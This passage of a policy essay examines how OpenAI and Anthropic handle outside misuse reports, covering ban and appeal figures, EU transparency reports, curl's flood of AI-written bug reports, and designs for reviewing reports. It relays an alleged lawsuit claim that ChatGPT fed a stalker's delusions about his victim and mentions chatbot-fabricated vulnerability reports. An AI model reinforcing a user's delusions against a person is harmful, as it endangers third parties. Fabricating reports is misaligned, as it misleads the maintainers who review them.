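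With a chatbot, the reporter and the developer each have only part of the evidence. The woman has seen the page and knows that the accusations are false, but she doesn't know what her former partner typed. OpenAI may have the conversation, but it doesn't know what he did with the text or whether the accusations are true. If he asked for "a formal letter to an employer about an employee's conduct", the conversation wouldn't look like misuse. A page that frightens its recipient may also have been written as a scene for a crime novel and sent by someone other than the user who requested it.

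The reporter's knowledge matters more in AI misuse reporting than in a copyright dispute, because some facts will never appear in the developer's logs. The missing facts also make a false report harder to catch. A malicious reporter could write a threatening letter, claim that a rival produced it with Claude, and leave Anthropic to search for a conversation that never existed. If Anthropic found nothing, it couldn't tell whether the reporter was lying or the rival had used another model.

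The remedies also differ in scope, since a host can remove a single item and leave the rest of the account alone, whereas the developer's main response to serious misuse is to remove the account, which also ends the person's harmless uses. For API customers, Anthropic links its warnings to the level of violations across the whole account, so a business may be at risk because of what some of its customers do.

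This calls for stronger evidence. The earlier model used invented losses of 100 for a violation left up and 60 for a wrong removal, which gave a neutral threshold of 0.375. If the loss from a wrongful ban is 200, the threshold rises to 200/300, or 0.67. If the banned person also has an even chance of continuing with another chatbot, the ban prevents an average loss of only 50, and the threshold rises to 200/250, or 0.8. A warning or a limit on one feature would harm an innocent user less, so a developer could reasonably use those on weaker evidence.

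### What Anthropic's ban figures show

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, nearly eight times the total it reported for the second half of 2025 and more than sixteen times the total for the first half of that year.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
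| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, the share of bans appealed hardly changed, but the success rate of appeals tripled. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people. It could also have become more generous with appeals. A third possibility is that it cleared a backlog from 2025, since the company doesn't say when the overturned bans took place.

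The 10.6 per cent covers only bans that were appealed, so it can't be applied to all bans. About 96 per cent were never appealed, and users choose whether to appeal, as they do at the EU's dispute bodies. If the other bans were wrong just as often, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true figure is probably much lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, and many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones. It is probably higher than the 42,000 bans overturned, because some innocent users will have given up. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so the overturned bans are only those it agrees were wrong.

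Anthropic's totals also combine bans for repeatedly violating its usage policy, signing up from an unsupported country and breaking its terms of service, and it doesn't publish a figure for each. Distillation can't explain much of the increase, because the roughly 49,000 fake accounts that Anthropic attributed to four Chinese labs in February and June would be about 0.4 per cent of the total even if it had banned them all in that half-year.

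Anthropic doesn't separate bans prompted by a complaint from bans prompted by its own software. The closest it comes to a breakdown is its count of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material. Software accounted for 97 per cent of the 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, with 12,614 coming from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from looking for new ones. Automatic detection works unusually well for known images, so outside reports may matter more for harassment or fraud, where the harm happens where the software can't detect it.

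OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for child safety reports and government requests for user data, but no worldwide total of bans or appeals. OpenAI can also suspend many accounts by mistake at once. *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, refers to a mass suspension on 5 July 2026. OpenAI reported the problem as resolved in its status updates, but someone replied to a user in the thread that an account that was still suspended probably needed an individual review.

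### The EU transparency reports

The DSA should fill some of these gaps. The European Commission says hosting services must publish how many notices they receive from users and trusted flaggers, how much content they take down, and the error rate of their automated moderation. Both companies published reports for 2025.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the whole calendar year and five services: ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of Sora. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December and only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. The report's overview doesn't list these aspects, but it mentions blocked web addresses in search and action against accounts. Anthropic's help pages also treat shared conversations as reportable content.

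The only count OpenAI gives in its letter is zero orders from EU governments to remove content or hand over information. It puts the number of notices, the actions that followed and the median handling times in a separate spreadsheet, and Anthropic also keeps its figures out of its overview. The Commission's standard format requires this and lets researchers compare companies, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a report is worth sending.

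The spreadsheets also need careful reading, as OpenAI's own notes make clear:

- OpenAI sorts notices by what the reporter alleged. If a reviewer finds a different violation, the notice stays under its original heading, so the number of notices about fraud is not the number of frauds.
- One piece of content can produce several actions, such as removing a post and closing the account, and OpenAI counts each one.
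- It files warnings under suspensions of service, which makes suspensions look more common than they were.
- A handling time of "0 hours" means up to half an hour.
- The median time for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, whatever the number of reports in each.

Taking the median of the subcategory medians could mislead badly. Suppose a category has three subcategories with 10, 10 and 980 reports, and their median handling times are 1, 2 and 200 hours. The category's published median would be 2 hours, although at least 490 of the 1,000 reporters waited 200 hours or more. OpenAI's real categories may be much more even, but anyone using the handling times should start from the subcategories.

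Anthropic reasonably notes that the Commission's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The Commission designed them for companies that host other people's posts, and the notice figures are clearest for website-like features of a chatbot, such as shared links. The figures could provide very little information about private conversations that someone later used to hurt a person who never had an account.

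### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in a category that had included only Google Search and Bing. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September. Anthropic said its average for the six months to October 2025 was "well below" the threshold.

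The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and also searches the web. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued in February for a broader classification, in which ChatGPT is a search engine, a hosting service because it stores what users type, and something close to an online platform because users can publish custom GPTs for other people.

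The classification matters to someone reporting misuse because Article 16 applies to hosts, which store information that users provide. A custom GPT easily fits that description. An answer that ChatGPT wrote in a private chat fits less well, because the user supplied the prompt and OpenAI's model supplied the words. If Article 16 doesn't cover the answer, the woman in the example may have no right under that article to a reasoned decision about it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the Commission has left open how the chat function is classified. They see a case for treating it as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess.

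From around the turn of the year, OpenAI must also assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties don't give individual reporters any new rights, but an auditor could ask how OpenAI matches reports to accounts and how many reports it wrongly rejects. Researchers might also be able to find out whether trusted flaggers get better responses to their notices than the public does.

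### How much power an outside reporter has

Someone outside OpenAI or Anthropic who reports misuse controls only part of the first of the six decisions in the Scribd case. She chooses which text to complain about, but the company decides which account, if any, the text belongs to. The company also decides whether the text breaks a rule, what the penalty is, how quickly to act and whether to reverse the penalty. An ordinary person can't make either company look for a conversation, whereas LaLiga can take a pirate server offline without asking anyone first.

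A person who reports misuse probably has more influence when she can give a link, because the company can then check her claim in a few minutes. She also has more influence if she has resources beyond the reporting form. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, for example, persuaded OpenAI to stop making videos of him. For everyone else, the company is more likely to do too little than too much. This reduces the danger from malicious reporters, but it hurts people with real complaints.

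The companies also have a financial stake in these decisions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) describes a filing that Anthropic made before a planned sale of shares. Customers whose use broke its rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. Anthropic disclosed this and has banned millions of accounts, which counts in its favour. But closing a free account costs it almost nothing, so a report against a large business customer is a much harder test of whether it will enforce its rules.

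A California lawsuit shows how little a report may achieve even when the reporter knows who the user is. The plaintiff, suing anonymously as Jane Doe, says her former boyfriend stalked her while ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that a human team reviewed and restored it the next day, although the account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named people he was targeting.

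She sent OpenAI a notice of abuse in November 2025. She says OpenAI called it "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. OpenAI may dispute her allegations. If they are accurate, the company already had stronger evidence than she could have supplied, and its human reviewer made a worse decision than its software.

She sued in April 2026. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that OpenAI had suspended the account by then, and that within about a week of the suit Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing on 6 May. Neither company's reporting process offers a decision by someone other than the developer, so she needed a lawsuit to get one, five months after her notice.

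## Designing a misuse reporting process that resists interested reporters

If an AI developer suspended every reported account, it would act on reports like Jane Doe's, but Doe's former boyfriend could also have had her account suspended, and a company could do the same to its competitors' staff. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by giving reporters very little power, which leaves real victims waiting. A developer can make better use of reports without letting reporters decide which accounts to suspend, though almost every way of doing so has a drawback.

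### Reviewing every report

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports, each about a different account, and 7,000 are valid. It could suspend every reported account, or employ reviewers who uphold 95 per cent of the valid reports and reject 90 per cent of the invalid ones. A business rival of some of the users then submits 5,000 false reports.

| | Suspending every reported account | Reviewing first |
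|---|---|---|
| Accounts rightly suspended | 7,000 | 6,650 |
| Valid reports missed | 0 | 350 |
| Accounts wrongly suspended | 3,000 | 300 |
| Accounts wrongly suspended after the rival's reports | 8,000 | 800 |

Review prevents nine out of ten wrong suspensions, but the reviewers also reject valid reports from 350 people. Even if the reviewers work as well as before, the rival's reports raise the share of the developer's suspensions that are wrong from about 4 per cent to 11 per cent.

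Reviewers may do worse than before if the rival's reports are more convincing. If they reject only 60 per cent of those reports, wrong suspensions reach 2,300. Reviewers may also not have time to read every report. A team that can read only 10,000 of the 15,000 would leave a third unread, probably including more than 2,000 valid ones, so the rival can hurt victims even without getting any accounts suspended.

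### What happened to the curl project

A chatbot can now write 5,000 false reports, which used to take a lot of typing. The best evidence of how this affects reviewers comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. People report suspected security flaws in curl to a team of maintainers. In September 2025 the team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2025). During one stretch of October 2026 it received about ten a day (Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026).

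At first, many of the reports were fabricated. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that concerned a function that did not exist and included fake output from a debugging tool. Stenberg estimated that one report in six had once identified a real security flaw, but that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. The project paid $500 to $10,000 for genuine flaws until January 2026, when it stopped because of the volume of worthless reports.

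The reports then improved, which made reviewing them harder. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that fabricated reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that AI had some part in all of the hundreds of reports received in the preceding months. Most are accurate, so the maintainers can't dismiss them quickly. In slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report takes hours to days of work. He quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and spending half an hour on each would cost $128,000 in staff time. The company had reason to choose a striking case, but even if the ratio were much smaller, reviewing the findings would cost more than producing them.

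Anthropic also sends curl reports. Its OSS-Scanner service looks for security flaws in open-source projects that sign up, and on 5 November 2026 it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs.
- One was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw that it warned about.

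The scanner therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but classified it correctly in only five. Part of this gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. In early December the scanner sent 25 more findings, which the team put off until after its next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 5 December 2026.

A developer could similarly expect machine-written misuse reports to contain accurate quotations and exaggerated conclusions. Curl's maintainers can check a good report by running the short program it includes to trigger the flaw. But a developer can't rerun an act of harassment, and finding no record of it in the logs proves little. A false misuse report could therefore be as polished as the curl reports of 2026 while having no more substance than those of 2025.

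Refusing machine-written reports would be a mistake, because a frightened person, or one writing in a second language, may well ask a chatbot for help. Stenberg rejects the idea for curl because ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed, however it was found. A developer can ask for evidence that takes some effort to fake. *Raising the bar*, GitHub's advice to people who report flaws in its own products, recommends building a working proof first, because one validated finding is more valuable than ten speculative ones. The equivalent for a misuse report would be the original file or message, showing where and when it appeared. Some real victims would find this harder to provide, such as a woman who has only heard from a colleague about the page her employer received. Her report should still count, but on its own it would justify little more than a search of the logs.

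### What to ask the reporter

The reporter knows some facts that the developer can't find out, and the developer can judge other things better.

| What the reporter supplies | What the developer works out |
|---|---|
| The text or image, and where and when it appeared | Whether its model produced it, and for which account |
| What is false or unauthorised about it | Whether the user's conversations fit that account of events |
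| Whether anybody is in danger now | How soon to act, and how |
| Their relationship to the suspected user, and any payment or lawsuit | How much supporting evidence to look for |

The third row lets reporters influence how soon somebody reads their report, but not what happens to the account. It should be a question of fact rather than a severity rating, because reporters tend to rate their own reports as severe. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that researchers almost never understate a problem, and that the curl team could quickly place over 90 per cent of submissions below its two most serious categories. A quick first reading can correct most exaggerated claims of urgency, but the developer has to pay someone to read every report once.

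Searching the logs can also violate the privacy of the person reported. A jealous husband could report his wife to have strangers read her private conversations, or to learn from the reply whether she has an account. To limit this, the developer could have software search for matching passages first and let a person open only the conversations that contain them. The developer would also have to avoid revealing in its replies whether an account exists, so a genuine victim might learn less than she wants.

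It is worth asking reporters about their interest in the outcome, because a false answer can later help prove deliberate deception. The question will not stop liars, however. The curl project added a question to its form about whether the reporter had used AI, and Brockmeier reports that people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. The developer should not treat an interest as a reason for disbelief, since victims also have a strong interest in the outcome. It could require a second reviewer when the reporter competes with the accused, but this would delay some honest complaints from competitors.

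Several developers could adopt the same form and let a reporter send it to all of them at once. This would help someone who has a page of text but doesn't know which company's model wrote it. But it would also expose private details to more companies and let a dishonest reporter send all of them the same false claim.

### Track records and limits

Some reporting systems give people more power when their earlier reports were accurate. Brands in Amazon's *Project Zero* can remove suspected counterfeits from its shops themselves. They take a ten-minute training course and lose access if their accuracy falls below 99 per cent. Amazon says it monitors their removals and sends each affected seller a notice.

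A record like this means little until somebody has sent many reports. A reporter who is right 99 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 reports, which would put them below Amazon's standard. One who is right only 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of making none. Track records are therefore useful for judging charities, law firms and companies, but not someone who reports a former partner once.

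HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for security flaws, including curl's, lets reporters recover from past mistakes. Under its *Signal Requirements*, each programme can set a minimum score for reporters, based on their reports over the past 365 days. People below the minimum get three trial reports, shared across all the programmes whose minimum they miss. If any of their reports proves valid, they get all three back. If they use up all three, they can try again after 90 days.

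Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, adopted a minimum score for people reporting vulnerabilities after receiving over 30 reports in a month. In February 2026 it stopped accepting HackerOne reports from new researchers with no score, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They now have to contact its security team on Slack. That may be reasonable for professional researchers, but a stalking victim is nearly always a new reporter, so a developer that copied this rule would shut out the people who most need the process.

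A developer could read every first report and use track records only to grant extras, such as faster review or permission to send many reports together. These extras could lapse after a year unless the reporter's record stayed good, whereas trusted flaggers in the EU keep their status until a regulator removes it. The developer should count a report against the reporter only after showing that it was false. Otherwise, victims would lose standing whenever the abuser turned out to have used another company's chatbot.

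New identities are also less useful to a liar if new accounts start without extra privileges. Stenberg found that a banned reporter could open another account the next day, but under this rule a rival who did so would gain only another place in the ordinary queue.

Limiting how many reports each person can have open slows a rival who files false ones. In October 2026 curl limited each contributor to two open code proposals, whether or not they used AI. Suppose a developer set the same limit for ordinary misuse reports, with each report covering one incident. If each report took a week to review, a rival with 65 accounts would need about nine months to get through 5,000 false reports. A group that helps hundreds of fraud victims would need permission to send more. If one report leads staff to a network of linked accounts, they can use the evidence in the logs to act against the others too.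 Anthropic's notice to GitHub, by contrast, led to the removal of thousands of projects that nobody had examined.

### Temporary measures and what to tell the accused

In the earlier model with invented losses, a permanent ban was justified only if the report had at least about a 67 per cent chance of being true. A three-day pause would hurt an innocent user much less. If the pause causes an innocent user a loss of 10 and prevents a loss of 20 when the report is true, it is justified above about 33 per cent. The developer could use the pause to investigate and hear from the user before deciding on a ban.

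A pause alerts guilty users, who may delete their conversations or open new accounts, so the developer would have to preserve the records before the pause begins. Staff would also have to review objections. If, in the example, 60 per cent of the 300 wrongly suspended users and 10 per cent of the 6,650 rightly suspended users objected, staff would read 845 objections to find the 180 from wrongly suspended users.

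A right to object is useful only if the accused knows what to answer. Italian website owners had five days to contest a Piracy Shield block, but many did not know the block existed. In a harassment case, though, those details may identify the victim. A man who learns somebody has complained about a letter to a particular employer will know who complained.

Part of the solution is to base the notice on the user's own conversations whenever those conversations prove the violation. The developer can give the dates, the relevant passages and the rule, and use the same wording whether its software or a reporter found the problem. The user then can't tell from the notice whether anybody reported them, though they may still guess.

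Sometimes the case depends on something only the reporter knows, such as whether an accusation is false. The developer could ask for her consent before revealing anything that could identify her, and give the accused a warning or another minor penalty if she refuses. Some guilty users would escape a ban this way. A company reporting a competitor has much less need for secrecy, and the accused may need its name to explain the dispute. Courts also have to decide when to protect an accuser's identity. A federal judge in California let women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes stay anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

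### Punishing lies

Google's case against two men accused of sending false copyright notices from 65 accounts shows the limits of suing. In its complaint, Google (2023) said that the men appeared to be connected with websites selling printed T-shirts. Google says in *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that their notices removed more than 100,000 businesses' websites. That figure may be too high, because the complaint counts web addresses and one shop can have many. The men never appeared in court. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that the judge ruled for Google by default and banned them from sending false notices or opening new Google accounts, but such a ban may not deter someone who has already opened 65 accounts.

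The threat of a penalty can frighten honest people more than liars who hide their identities. A developer can reduce this problem by letting reporters say how sure they are. A woman who writes that she suspects her former partner used ChatGPT to write a page has told the truth even if he wrote it himself. The developer could reserve penalties for falsehoods the reporter must have known about, such as a forged message or a false identity, and say so on the form. It could then remove any extras, close the reporter's account and, in serious cases, reveal the reporter's identity to the person falsely accused, who could then sue. Careless reporters would escape punishment, as careless copyright claimants do in the United States, but they would do less damage because their reports wouldn't determine the outcome.

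### Checking the developer's own decisions

The developer's reviewers have interests too, including their employer's revenue and their own workload. Since late October the curl project has handled its less serious reports in public, and Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites anyone to challenge the team's verdicts. A developer can't publish reports full of private conversations and threats, but it could have a separate team recheck a random sample of decisions.

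In the example without the rival, reviewers suspend 6,950 accounts, 300 of them wrongly. A random sample of 300 suspensions would contain about 13 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 2 percentage points either way. Checking them at half an hour each would take 150 hours. Appeals can't produce this estimate, because users choose whether to appeal. The auditors should also sample the 3,050 rejected reports, since 350 of them were correct. However, an audit can only correct the decisions it samples, and auditors who work for the developer may miss the same problems the developer does.

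Outside review matters most when the developer claims to be the harmed party, as Anthropic did when it banned accounts for distillation. The developer could close the accounts immediately and, if a customer objected, have a reviewer with no competing product examine the logs in confidence. It could also wait for that review before naming a company to a government. The reviewer would cost money, see other customers' conversations and perhaps depend on the developer for future work. Reviewing every ban this way would be far too expensive at Anthropic's scale, but only a small share of its bans can have concerned harm to Anthropic itself.

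Software security has a modest version of this. Stenberg's team at curl has discussed dismissing all its least serious reports. But the programme that assigns public identification numbers to vulnerabilities has an appeals process, and Stenberg expects that if curl refused to number a real vulnerability, somebody else would. That possibility limits what an overloaded team can ignore, even if few reporters appeal.

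### When waiting is the larger error

These safeguards take time, which a person under threat may not have. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that after OpenAI restored the man's account in the Doe case, he repeatedly wrote to its safety team asking for urgent help, described the situation as life-threatening and copied Doe. In January, about two months after she sent her own report, police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. These are mostly allegations from her lawsuit. If they are accurate, OpenAI had an automated flag, the conversations, his messages and her report. It might have found an innocent explanation for any one of them, but hardly for all four, so whoever reads a new report needs to see everything the company already has on that account.

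The earlier model supports acting quickly. Suppose the threatened harm would cause a loss of 1,000 and a two-day suspension has a one in ten chance of preventing it. If the report is true, suspension prevents a loss of 100 on average. If suspending an innocent user causes a loss of 10, suspension is worthwhile when the report has more than a 9 per cent chance of being true.

But a liar would soon learn to claim that somebody was in danger. If that claim alone were enough for a suspension, all 5,000 of the rival's false reports would succeed. The developer could first have software check whether the account's conversations mention the person said to be at risk, which would take minutes and probably filter out most of the rival's reports. The check would not stop an abusive man from reporting the woman he is abusing, because she may well have asked the chatbot for advice about him. So a person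 has to read the matching conversations within hours, including at night and on weekends, which is expensive.

Suspension may also fail to protect anyone. Doe asked the court to make OpenAI block the man's account, prevent him from opening new ones, tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT and preserve his full chat logs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI agreed only to block the account. Reliably stopping him from opening new accounts would probably require checking every new user's identity, and telling her about his attempts would reveal his activity to another person. Preserving the logs looks much easier.

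A suspended user may also guess who reported him and retaliate. The reporter is probably the best judge of that danger, so the developer should normally ask her before suspending the account. But her objection can't be final if his conversations name other people he wants to hurt, because they have had no chance to say what they want.
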